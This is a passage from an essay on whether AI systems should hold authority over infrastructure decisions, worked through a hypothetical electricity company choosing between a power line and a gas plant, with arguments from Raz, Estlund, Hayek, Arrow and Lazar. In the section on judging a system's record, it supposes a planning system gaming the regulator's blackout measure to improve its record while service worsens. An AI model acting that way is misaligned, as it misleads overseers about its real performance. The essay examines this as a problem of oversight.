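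None of these trials had a human manager running the same shop for comparison, and many new cafés lose money. The founders of Andon Labs also told Observer that they wanted to find the agent's limits rather than earn a retailer's margins. The trials therefore cannot establish that a person would have done better overall. They do show that models that write competent emails and find obscure suppliers can also make mistakes that a new barista would catch. A grid planner that works mostly by calculation might make fewer such mistakes, or it might make equally basic errors about the grid.

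### Average performance and rare disasters

A system that usually makes better decisions than a human planner can still do worse on average. Suppose the planner wastes $10 million on every project, while the system wastes $2 million on 99 projects out of 100 and $2 billion on the hundredth. The system does better 99% of the time, but its average loss is about $22 million per project, more than double the planner's.

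The company would struggle to discover this in advance. If a system completes *n* independent projects without a disaster, its disaster rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred disaster-free projects are therefore compatible with a rate of 3%, three times the rate in the example. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 disaster-free projects, but a regional electricity company may build only a few dozen large lines in a generation. Simulated projects can make up the shortfall only if the simulator includes whatever causes the disasters.

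Human planners also have disasters, such as the worst 4% of transmission lines, so a fair test compares the system's disasters with theirs. But planners at twenty companies tend to make different mistakes at different times, whereas twenty companies that rely on one model may all make the same mistake in the same year. On present evidence, it is plausible that a machine is more reliable at forecasting costs, which people do badly and a simple table already does better, but nobody has shown that it is more reliable at making the whole decision.

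### From knowing better to having authority

Even if an autonomous system were shown to be the most competent to decide, the step from competence to authority would still need an argument. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered one in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his "service conception", authorities exist to serve the people they bind. His normal justification thesis says that a person is normally subject to another's authority if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the other's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself. For example, a hiker who wants to get down a mountain alive in fog does better by obeying the guide than by working out the route herself.

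The word "binding" matters because the hiker could instead treat the guide's instructions as advice. Suppose that the system picks the better of two candidates 90% of the time and the board 70%, with independent errors. They disagree in 34% of cases, and the system is right in 27 of those 34. If the board overrules the system whenever they disagree, it is following its own judgement and is right 70% of the time. If it accepts every decision, it is right 90% of the time. To do better still, it would have to recognise when the system was wrong, for instance because it knew of a flood that the system's maps had missed. Raz concludes that an authority's directive should replace the reasons behind it in the subject's thinking. A subject who weighs those reasons again for herself loses the benefit of the authority's better judgement.

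Raz also limits authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. He states this independence condition explicitly in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). A matchmaker who could find everyone the ideal spouse would still have no authority over whom people marry. Almost everyone would rather have transmission towers spaced correctly than choose the spacing themselves. That preference is much less clear when the question is whether a family gives up a farm it has worked for generations.

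The thesis also has to hold for each person separately. The company's engineers have a professional reason to keep supply reliable, and they may serve it best by accepting the system's tower designs. The farmer has a reason to contribute her fair share to the region's needs, but she also has reasons that the company's aims leave out. Even a system that serves the company perfectly may not help her comply with her own reasons at all. Under Raz's theory, the system could therefore have authority over the engineers without having any over her.

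In *Against Democracy* (2016), the political philosopher Jason Brennan asks the reader to imagine a jury that convicts a defendant after ignoring or misunderstanding the evidence. The defendant has grounds for complaint even if the trial followed the proper procedure. Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is presumptively unjust to take people's property or liberty, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He argues that electorates often violate this principle and defends experiments with epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. His proposals include extra votes for citizens who pass a test and a council of experts that could veto laws.

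The farmers could use the same principle against a board that took their land without reading the forecasts, but it would not give them a reason to accept the machine. Brennan is careful to present the principle as a reason to disqualify incompetent decision-makers, which leaves open who should take over.

In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines an AI that makes political decisions instead of advising on them. He considers the objections that people are political beings who need to take part in government, that legitimacy requires participation, and that machines lack morality, transparency and accountability. Sætra concludes that none of these defeats the proposal, provided that people keep control of society's fundamental goals and that mechanisms for control and backup are in place.

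For the electricity company, the board and the regulator would then set the aims, and the system would choose the project. This division of labour is attractive if the aims are precise. But if the aim is as vague as "reliable at a fair price", the system would set part of the goal itself, and Sætra's defence would no longer apply.

### Objections to rule by experts

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them, but he denies that this gives those people authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that political power over people needs a justification acceptable to all of them who hold reasonable points of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the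 experts are, so expertise cannot give anyone the right to rule. The farmer, for example, may accept that good planners exist and still reasonably doubt that the company's vendor sells one.

Defenders of epistocracy can partly reply with Brennan's negative principle, which disqualifies the incompetent without giving anyone else authority. But someone still has to decide about the line, and if the board, the regulator and the voters are all disqualified because they decide less well than the machine, only the machine is left. Estlund would answer that the farmer could still reasonably reject the ranking that put the machine in charge.

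Another reply draws on an example in Estlund's own book. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who knows what to do gives orders to help the injured. Estlund argues that a passenger who refuses to accept those orders acts wrongly and still has a duty to obey. If a storm had cut power to a hospital and only the system could reroute supply in time, the same argument might justify giving it temporary authority. But the choice between a power line and a gas plant takes years, which is usually long enough to ask people and compare other ways of deciding.

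Political scientist Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) gives the classic critique of what he called guardianship, government by a class of people with superior knowledge. Guardians would need to know which ends are right and how to reach them, and would need the virtue to pursue those ends instead of their own interests. Dahl doubted that any group could meet all these requirements. Experts usually know a narrow field, and many policy questions are about how much risk to accept, which cannot be settled by technical knowledge alone. A grid engineer can calculate that a cheaper plan adds two hours of blackout a decade, but she cannot determine from her training whether customers should accept them for a lower bill.

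An AI system could avoid some of the weaknesses that Dahl found in people. It could combine knowledge from many fields, and it has no relatives to favor when awarding contracts. But the system's owner may have private interests, and the question about blackouts is still about values, however much information the system has.

Dahl also distinguished relying on an expert from giving up final control. A patient who does whatever her doctor recommends can still change doctors. Supporters of machine decision-making can accept this and propose delegating decisions to the system, much as legislatures delegate interest rates to central banks. This is easier to defend than rule by the most competent, but the system's authority then comes from being delegated by someone entitled to do so, and its competence is only a reason to delegate.

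### The cost of refusing to delegate

People who keep a decision for themselves also impose its consequences on others who never agreed to them. If the board takes three extra years to approve the line, an old gas plant may run three years longer, and the families beside it will breathe the fumes. Those families can also ask the board, "What makes you boss?" If a system could cut the overrun on a billion-dollar plant from 16% to 8%, it would save $80 million, or $40 for each of two million customers, and a board that refused its help would owe those customers an explanation.

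Human control of construction also allows theft. For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Engineers dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost, and Olken compared these estimates with the villages' accounts. About a quarter of the reported spending was missing. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, the missing share fell by eight percentage points. The missing money supports the complaint that the failings of human officials are expensive for the public. But the effect of the audits shows that better checks can reduce those failings without removing the officials' authority, and software could carry out many of the checks.

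The loss from refusing to give a system authority is therefore only the difference between what it would achieve as the decision-maker and what it achieves as an adviser. In electricity dispatch, that difference is almost the whole benefit of using the system, because no board can consider advice every five minutes. For a power line that takes a decade to build, a board loses little by studying the system's forecasts for a month. It loses much more if it ignores good forecasts or if its directors are taking bribes, and in those cases the argument for moving the decision elsewhere is much stronger.

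### Judging a system's record

All of these arguments assume that someone can tell how well the system decides. Tony Rost, an independent researcher who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that theories of authority share this assumption without stating it. He uses "cognitive comparability" to mean a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. On Raz's theory, people need not understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its results. Rost argues that if the gap in ability were large enough, people could not do even that.

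One difficulty is that a powerful system changes the world in which people would have to judge it. Once the line is built, nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had built the gas plant instead. If only the system can estimate that, the company is relying on the system to evaluate itself. A system that understands its performance measures better than its overseers do can also influence the results. Suppose that the regulator counts only blackouts longer than five minutes. The system could choose projects that turn long blackouts into many short ones, improving its record while the service got worse. The regulator could adopt a better measure, but recognising one may require the ability it lacks.

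Rost develops the argument with six tests from political theory and AI safety: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience. Existing institutions get mixed results. For example, central banks do fairly well on accountability because legislators and their economists can check whether inflation is on target. He then applies the tests to an imagined superintelligent system that people could override and whose limited mandate they would have to renew periodically. The system fails four of the six tests in ways he considers structural. Better institutions might repair the failures on scope and resilience, but he thinks those on legitimacy and freedom from domination would need new theory.

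Rost's argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and its result depends on how he sets up the case. He assumes a single system, so no rival can expose its errors, though he accepts that several systems with different aims might check one another. In Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper it supervised, which suggests that such systems would also need different blind spots. Rost also assumes that the system tries to carry out its mandate. A real system might not, which makes his conclusion more worrying. Finally, he assumes that people could not follow the system's reasoning even with full access to it. If researchers could translate that reasoning into terms people understand, the failure of legitimacy would become an engineering problem.

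An obvious objection is that a ruler nobody can understand was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because existing institutions get varied results on them. That answers only part of the objection, because he also defines a gap in ability as "radical" when it leaves overseers unable to judge the system well enough for the usual checks to work. The checks therefore fail almost by definition when the gap is radical. Whether it is radical for a particular system and task remains an open question.

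People can judge a strong chess program by its wins even if they cannot follow its calculations. Rost himself suggests that an acceptable proposal might have to limit such a system to areas where people can assess it by outcomes. Planning a power grid falls only partly within that limit. Within a few years, the electricity company could check the system's forecasts of cost and completion date against the actual figures. It would take decades to learn whether the line had been a better choice than the gas plant, and by then the company would have planned its next projects around the line.

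## Whether there is a correct answer to what should be built

The argument for giving decisions to the most competent party depends on there being a right answer to find. If the electricity company's board and regulator have fixed exactly how much each aim counts, there usually is one, and a computer may find it sooner than a person. If they have not, two planners with the same perfect forecasts can choose different projects without either making a mistake.

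### The line and the gas plant in numbers

Suppose the planning system predicts the effects of both candidates perfectly, and compares each with building nothing:

| | Line | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' savings per year | $40 million | $55 million |
| Carbon dioxide per year | 200,000 tonnes less | 100,000 tonnes more |
| Households displaced | 50 | 5 |

To rank the candidates, the company has to convert these effects into one unit. With carbon at $80 a tonne, the line's avoided emissions are worth $16 million a year, bringing its total to $56 million. The plant's extra emissions cost $8 million, leaving $47 million. The company then has to subtract something for the households that lose their homes.

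| Yearly loss counted per displaced household | Line | Gas plant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 56 − 5 = $51 million | 47 − 0.5 = $46.5 million | Line |
| $200,000 | 56 − 10 = $46 million | 47 − 1 = $46 million | Neither |
| $300,000 | 56 − 15 = $41 million | 47 − 1.5 = $45.5 million | Gas plant |

The forecasts are the same in every row. The system could estimate part of the loss, such as rent, removal costs and missed harvests, but the company cannot determine from any forecast how much a family's attachment to its farm should count against lower bills for two million customers.

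The carbon price also combines an estimate with a value judgment. Economists can estimate the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide will do, but they must also decide how much damage a century from now should count today. In this example, the line is the better choice if the carbon price is above $50 plus $15 for every $100,000 assigned to each displaced household. At $40 a tonne, the plant is the better choice even if the households are assigned nothing.

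Forecasts still matter, because the line would lose in the first row too if it saved customers only $35 million. A capable planner can also reduce disagreement by finding better options. Suppose the system finds a longer route that displaces 20 households and saves customers $37 million, with the same effect on emissions. A director who counts each household at $150,000 would have chosen the original line, and one who counts it at $300,000 would have chosen the plant, but both now prefer the longer route. It is the best of the three for anyone whose figure lies between $100,000 and $400,000, so the directors can choose it without agreeing on the weight.

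Some philosophers would say that a correct weight still exists, and that a wise enough system might know it. They may be right, but the company could not check, because nothing that happens after the line is built will confirm that $200,000 was the right figure.

### Learning the weights from choices and votes

A supporter of machine decisions could reply that the system should learn the weights from people. Shops and streaming services already use customers' past choices to predict what they want, and a planning system could study house sales, compensation claims and votes.

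The system would first have to decide what to measure. A farming family with modest savings might be able to pay at most $50,000 a year to stay, yet refuse to leave for less than $300,000. Both figures accurately describe the family's preferences. The system would choose the line if it used what the family would pay, and the plant if it used what the family would accept. Using the first figure treats the land as the company's unless the family can buy the company off, while using the second treats it as the family's. More data about the family would not settle whether the family or the company has the right to the land.

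Past sales are also a biased guide, because they come from people who were willing to sell. And people may not have a figure in mind until they have to choose. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes its author choosing fire insurance for a new home, and claims that nobody could have known the right amount of cover for him before he decided. This is too strong as a general claim, since companies predict many purchases fairly well, but it is plausible for a family that has never thought of its farm as something with a price.

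Even where companies have plenty of data, people can know things about themselves that the data leave out. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) finds that people predict their own film ratings better than recommender systems do. A friend's enthusiasm for a film, for instance, is missing from the platform's data unless somebody reports it. Films are very different from farms, but a recommender has thousands of ratings to learn from, while a planner may have no record of families in the same position.

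Suppose the system has overcome all this and has measured everyone's weight exactly. Of every 100 residents, 60 would count a displaced household at $100,000 and 40 at $500,000. Using the median, $100,000, would lead to building the line, while using the average, $260,000, would lead to building the plant. Someone still has to choose between the median and the average.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

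The economist Kenneth Arrow studied this problem for rankings in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and set four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and its results never run in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
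- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. A majority vote between pairs of options can break the first, as it did for the three directors whose preferences ran in a circle. Other rules break the third. For example, five directors might each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the line first, the plant second and batteries third. The other two rank the plant first, batteries second and the line last. The plant wins with seven points to the line's six, but without batteries on the list, the line beats the plant by three votes to two. Whoever draws up the list could change the winner by adding an option that has no chance of winning.

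The theorem shows only that no rule is perfect in every case. Majority voting meets all the conditions when there are only two options. It also works well if the options lie along a single scale, such as from least to most construction, and each director likes an option less the further it is from his or her favourite. With an odd number of directors, the middle director's favourite then beats every alternative.

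Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, which don't show how much anyone stands to gain or lose. The plant saves the average customer $7.50 a year more than the line does, and a ranking records that customer's preference for the plant the same way it records a farmer's preference for keeping her home. The theorem doesn't apply to the company's calculation, which adds up dollar amounts. But to add them up, the company has to assume that a dollar lost by a poor family counts the same as a dollar saved by a rich one, or choose some other weighting.

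The same theorem would apply to a machine that combined the same rankings. If the machine ignored them and imposed its own ranking, it would break the second condition whenever everyone disagreed with it. The theorem therefore doesn't justify dismissing voting as incoherent and letting a machine take over.

### Predicting an answer and being given one

Even if the system correctly predicts that a farmer would sell her field for $300,000 a year, she has not sold it until she agrees to. Before then she can refuse, bargain, ask for the towers to stand further from the house, or change her mind. Similarly, a town may learn from an accurate opinion poll how its referendum will end, but nobody takes office or starts building because of a poll.

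Doctors sometimes act on a prediction of consent, as when they operate on an unconscious patient who would almost certainly agree. They may do so because they cannot ask and cannot wait. A company planning a power line can usually ask the people affected and wait for their answer.

Inferred preferences are still useful as evidence. Public hearings tend to attract people with free evenings and strong opinions, and a system that studied the whole region might find that tenants and night-shift workers want something different. The board could then use that finding to decide whom to consult. But a better model of what people want does not settle who is entitled to set the weights, which is a question of legitimacy.

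### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued since 1920 over whether a central authority could decide what an economy should produce. Mises (1920) argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that it could not do so rationally, using a railway as one example. A railway makes it cheaper to move goods, but building it uses up iron, coal, machines and labour. To find out whether the saving justifies using these resources, a planner needs to express them and the saving in a common unit. Market prices provide one, because the owners of iron and coal sell them to whoever will pay most. If the state owned all the iron and coal, no one would bid for them, so they would have no prices. The state might know that people wanted wine more than oil, but it could not find the cheapest way to make either.

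Mises also saw that prices leave things out. Someone calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourism. Yet Mises thought that this beauty might determine whether the waterworks should be built, and that people have to judge such things directly. By his account, a market could not supply the company's whole figure for a displaced household. It would price the house, but someone would have to judge the value of the family's attachment to it.

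In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find usable prices without private owners. The board would announce a price for each input, and managers of state firms would choose the cheapest methods at those prices. The board would raise the price of a good when it ran short and lower it when there was too much. Consumers would still choose what to buy. But as Jacek Kochanowicz explains in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the board would also decide which public goods to provide, and how much of each. Many power lines would be public goods, so even in Lange's scheme the board would need some other way to decide how much they are worth.

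*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is the most influential answer to Lange. Hayek wrote that choosing the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if a planner had all the relevant information and a given set of preferences, but that no single mind ever has both. For example, a shipper knows about a half-empty boat, and an estate agent knows about a house that has just become available. This knowledge is local and often out of date within days, and official statistics lose it by lumping different things together.

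Prices let people act on what others know without having to learn it. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, although few of them know why the price rose. Hayek thought that knowledge of people's priorities was dispersed in this way too. He wrote that resources serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", so the planner is also missing the weights in the electricity company's calculation.

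### Faster computers

Part of the case against planning was that nobody could solve the equations. In his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev recalls a joke that, with the help of computers, a complete and balanced plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years. Lange had already declared the problem solved in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), where he wrote that if he were answering his critics again, he would put the equations on a computer and ask, "so what's the trouble?" He called the market a slow calculating device from before the electronic age.

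The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell worked this reply out in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They value each product by the labour that goes into it, directly and through its inputs, which gives one equation per product. For 10 million products, each made from 100 others, the standard textbook method of solving the equations takes about 3 × 10²⁰ multiplications, or ten years on a machine that does a trillion a second. But each product uses only a small fraction of the others, so a planner can work faster by guessing every product's value, correcting each guess using the values of its 100 inputs, and repeating. Twenty rounds take 2 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, or a fiftieth of a second. This greatly weakens the objection that no computer could ever keep up, although real planning is harder because firms can make the same product in different ways.

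Mises objected in 1920 to using labour as the unit of account. Two products can each take ten hours of labour while one uses twice as much of a scarce raw material. Labour accounting values them equally, even though making one leaves less of the material for other uses.

Computers also have to be given an aim. Lange wrote in 1967 that the planner has to choose what to maximise, such as the growth of national income, before the machine can calculate. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott sets aside how the planners arrive at their targets and assumes that they have effective property rights over all means of production. That is reasonable in a paper about algorithms, but it leaves out both the weights and the authority to act on them. In their book, Cockshott and Cottrell propose ways to fill this gap, including a market for consumer goods and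 popular votes on large budget questions. Those parts of the plan come from people's decisions, which faster computers do not replace.

### Cybersyn

*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), by the historian Eden Medina, describes how Chile tried to manage part of its economy by computer under the socialist president Salvador Allende. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run the industries the government was nationalising. Under their system, Cybersyn, factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, a network for typed messages. A program there checked the figures for unusual changes. It warned the factory first, and passed the problem to a higher level only if the factory had not solved it within a set time.

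The network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. Officials used the telex machines to learn where goods were running short and to direct the trucks that were still driving. The computer program contributed little, since people were sending messages to each other. Beer's team also built a futuristic control room, but it never went into regular use, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

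The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* presents Cybersyn as an attempt at the computer planning that Lange had in mind, but Cybersyn was more modest. It did not solve equations for the whole economy or choose which factories to build, and it was designed to give the people on the spot the first chance to fix a problem. Its brief history is therefore poor evidence for either side of the calculation debate, though it suggests that local discretion and a central computer can coexist.

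### Knowledge, incentives and discovery

Hayek's objection about local knowledge has weakened in some places but not in others. Cameras, sensors and sales records now capture much that used to stay in people's heads, and a retailer's headquarters may know about surplus stock before the shop manager does. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is held from where it is processed, and notes that information in societies is usually dispersed even when one office does the calculating. A planner may therefore have ample computing power and still lack the information. Speed also matters, and *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reads Hayek as making separate points about collecting knowledge and about reacting before it goes out of date.

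Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a customer asks for more time to repay a loan. A model trained on recordings of such meetings would learn only from what somebody had thought to record. This is a fair warning, but similar ones have been wrong before. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no theory could replace a driver's skill, and the institute admits that self-driving cars now work. It answers that reading people differs in kind from steering a car, which may be true, though it offers no test of this claim.

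Incentives are a separate problem, because people may have a reason not to say what they know. Mises thought managers of state firms would have little reason to innovate or take responsibility, since they owned no share of the results. A machine does not need financial incentives, but it relies on reports from people who do. Suppose the displaced households would each accept $150,000 a year, in which case the line should be built. If they know the system uses their answers to weigh their losses, they can block the line by claiming $250,000. The company has a reason to report a lower figure, such as $100,000. More intelligence might help the system detect false figures, but it would not stop either side from submitting them.

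The objection about discovery is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. Acemoglu (2023) distinguishes processing existing data from finding or producing new signals, and reads Hayek as claiming that markets are better at the latter. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys showed no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and customers learned they wanted it by seeing it.

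Lange used almost the same observation to argue for planning. He pointed out that people did not demand television sets before there was a television industry, so current prices are a poor guide to investments that will change what people want. Both arguments apply to the transmission line. It might attract data centres that nobody has proposed yet, and neither current prices nor a model of current customers would predict them. Many companies making different bets would have a better chance of finding such uses than one planner with one model. But a region can hardly build five competing transmission lines to compare them, so the argument from discovery is weaker for power lines than for tape players.

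### When AI moves decisions to the centre

The most developed recent attempt to reopen the debate is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They ask when an organisation does better with headquarters in control of its assets, and when it does better with local managers in control. In their model, a café manager decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She tries harder if she owns the ovens, because she could then earn something even if she left the chain. But headquarters can make the cafés worth more by running them together.

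Two numbers decide the matter. The first, λ, is how many times more an extra bit of effort yields when headquarters coordinates the cafés. The second, α, is the share of that effort's value, without coordination between cafés, that the manager could obtain on her own. With two managers, central control is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get 20% of the value alone, central control is certain to be worthwhile once coordination multiplies the yield by more than 1.6. It may also be worthwhile below that point.

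Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge. If what the manager knows cannot leave her head, her café is useless to headquarters without her. Central ownership then brings no gain from coordination and weakens her reasons to make an effort, so she should own the café. AI changes the result if it can record what she knows and pass it on. It also changes how much headquarters can handle. If there are *N* sites and headquarters can process only *K* of them, the condition becomes

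λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

With 20 sites and α still at 20%, coordination has to multiply the yield by 4.9 if headquarters can process five sites, but only by 1.2 if it can process all of them. A better computer can thus move decisions to the centre even if the sites have not changed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from retail. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples, and Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The four largest US retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% now. The two companies are good examples of how computing can centralize decisions. The rise in market share is weaker evidence, since a large chain can still leave decisions to its branches, and nearly all of the rise happened before modern AI. Brynjolfsson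 and Hitzig accept that past trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also expect exceptions for rare situations, unusual tastes, and decisions that people want a human to make.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well push decisions outward. He points out that a franchise's headquarters also has hard-won knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local café does is already in a manual. If AI gives the café owner the headquarters' knowledge, she may no longer need the franchise. He adds that one person with AI may do the work of a department, and that the technology may spread as quickly as the internet did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow this way, but expect decisions to centralise where the parts of a system depend heavily on one another. Their argument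 is therefore stronger for electricity grids than for cafés, because a new line in one district changes the flows in neighbouring districts.

Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism, as do other critics. Boettke and Giguère (2026) place AI in a long line of tools, from wartime planning to cybernetics, that people expected to bring the economy under control. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines has argued that central planning fails because productive knowledge is local and fleeting, and that centralised intelligence has the same problem. The failure of earlier tools to meet expectations is a reason for caution, but it does not show that AI will fail too.

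A more specific worry is that AI could reduce the supply of knowledge it learns from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who add a little to common knowledge when they study their own circumstances. If an AI gives them good advice, they study less, and common knowledge grows more slowly. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the same work, warns that useful general knowledge could gradually disappear. This effect is theoretical and has not yet been observed. If it happened at the electricity company, a system trained on what the district engineers know might do well for ten years and then have no experienced engineers left to learn from.

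The café model also assumes that the chain and its managers agree on what counts as output. They bargain over shares of it, but all of them want more. The districts along the transmission line have no such agreement, since one would lose 50 households and another would get cheaper power. If the company's headquarters took over the decision, it would have to put a dollar value on those households before it could coordinate the districts, and it would choose a different project at $100,000 than at $300,000.

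## What makes authority over infrastructure and production legitimate

If the farmers refuse to sell, the electricity company may still get its route. Most countries allow the state, or a company it has empowered, to take land for public works in return for compensation. This is called compulsory purchase in Britain and eminent domain in the United States. The farmer has to give up her field even if she rejects the forecasts, the price and how much weight the company gave to her home. An order to give up land therefore needs legitimacy, which makes an exercise of authority rightful.

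### Purpose, procedure and the right to decide

Lazar argues that power over other people must meet standards for what it is used for, how it is used and who holds it. He thinks power is open to objection even when it does good, because it exposes people to interference, puts some of them above others and takes away their control over decisions about their shared life. A good enough result can outweigh these objections, but they disappear only if the right people also follow the right procedures.

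Under the first standard, the company has to show that the line justifies taking people's farms. That would be hard if it passed over the longer route described earlier, which would spare 30 of the 50 households and cost customers only $3 million a year.

Lazar bases the second standard on the rule of law. The company has to follow rules that people know in advance, treat similar farms alike, tell the farmer why it wants her field and let her contest the decision. Somebody must also be able to review the company's conduct and dismiss those who persistently misuse the power. If the system priced 300 farms with one formula, the prices would be consistent, but the procedure would be unfair if an owner's appeal went back to the same formula.

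The third standard is the hardest for a machine to meet. In a democracy, the right to take land passes from voters to a legislature, and then to a regulator or a company. Finding the best route does not give anyone that right, which is a form of Estlund's objection to expert rule. Lazar's example is Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Google and Apple chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. He argues that the choice belonged to the health authorities, even if the companies struck the right balance.

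A well-known American case raised all three issues. In 2000 the city of New London, Connecticut, approved a plan to redevelop a neighbourhood beside the drug company Pfizer's new research centre, and let a private non-profit corporation take homes whose owners would not sell. Nine owners sued. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four for the city, partly because the city had planned the project carefully. The developers never built the project, Pfizer left, and the land stood empty for years. If a planning system had predicted this, the city would have had an excellent reason to leave the houses alone, but the system would still have had no right to decide.

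### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists often use a different set of three criteria. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which a government gains by responding to what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which it gains by solving their problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how openly, accountably and effectively a government turns citizens' wishes into results. The two sets overlap, but the same purchase can be legitimate under one and not the other.

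| Lazar's standard | Nearest counterpart | How they can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Justified purpose | Output | Two million customers get cheaper power, but 50 households bear an unjust loss |
| Right procedure | Throughput | The process is quick and well documented, but leaves the farmer no time to appeal |
| Right to decide | Input | The company consults every farmer and follows their wishes, but no law lets it take land |

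Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that good procedures cannot make up for a lack of either. If results could make up for everything else, a planning system could earn authority by planning well. Lazar's standards rule this out because each addresses a different complaint. The farmer could still object that she was denied a hearing even if power became cheaper, or that the company had no right to take her land even if the hearing was fair.

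### Reasons that people can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that governing power is legitimate only if the people who authorise it can find out whether its holders are using it properly. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders you to pick up a can, you cannot check whether he really is a constable, so it is doubtful that his order gives you any reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority.

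This test requires that a reasonably competent person be able to learn which rule selected the field, what evidence the company used, who approved the decision, and whether a small change in the figures would have moved the line. Citizens do not need to understand how a neural network works internally. In the earlier example, with carbon at $80 a tonne, the line beats the gas plant only if the company counts each displaced household's loss at less than $200,000 a year. The farmer would learn more from a page stating that figure than from a full copy of the software.

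Such an explanation can expose mistakes like the one in Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, in which an automated system sent debt notices to people it had wrongly identified as overpaid welfare recipients. The system averaged their yearly income, so someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. Anyone who knew the rule could see the mistake without knowing how to program.

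Defenders of opaque systems reply that accuracy matters more, since a patient would rather take a drug that works for unknown reasons than a weaker one that doctors fully understand. Lazar answers that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that patient and doctor share. The choice of the line has none of these in full, because nobody trials the rejected project and the company may profit from a line the farmer doesn't want.

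Another reply is that people are opaque too. A commissioner who votes for a route may not know her real reasons, and may invent better ones afterwards. Lazar answers that institutions can explain decisions without knowing anyone's real reasons, by recording the procedure, the evidence and the stated grounds. This is right, but it also supports machine authority, because a company can keep the same records about its software. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests publishing stable principles for a system, sending people short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and giving them a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered. Machine authority could therefore probably meet the condition of publicity, though doing so would be demanding.

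Learned systems raise a further difficulty because they judge a case by its resemblance to others. Such a system may set a low price for the farmer's land because similar farms sold cheaply. Human valuers also price land from comparable sales, so the method is not unfair in itself. It becomes unfair if the owner cannot point out what is different about her farm, such as a spring that waters every field, and have someone take it into account.

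### Equal standing

Even a well-explained decision can subject some people to the power of others. Lazar thinks the subjects of a wise and kind dictator would still have good reason to overthrow him. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that because people disagree about justice and misjudge one another's interests, they need to be able to see that society treats them as equals. An equal say in making its laws, he argues, lets them see this. If a vendor's engineers set the value of a displaced household, they have a say that neither the farmers nor the customers have.

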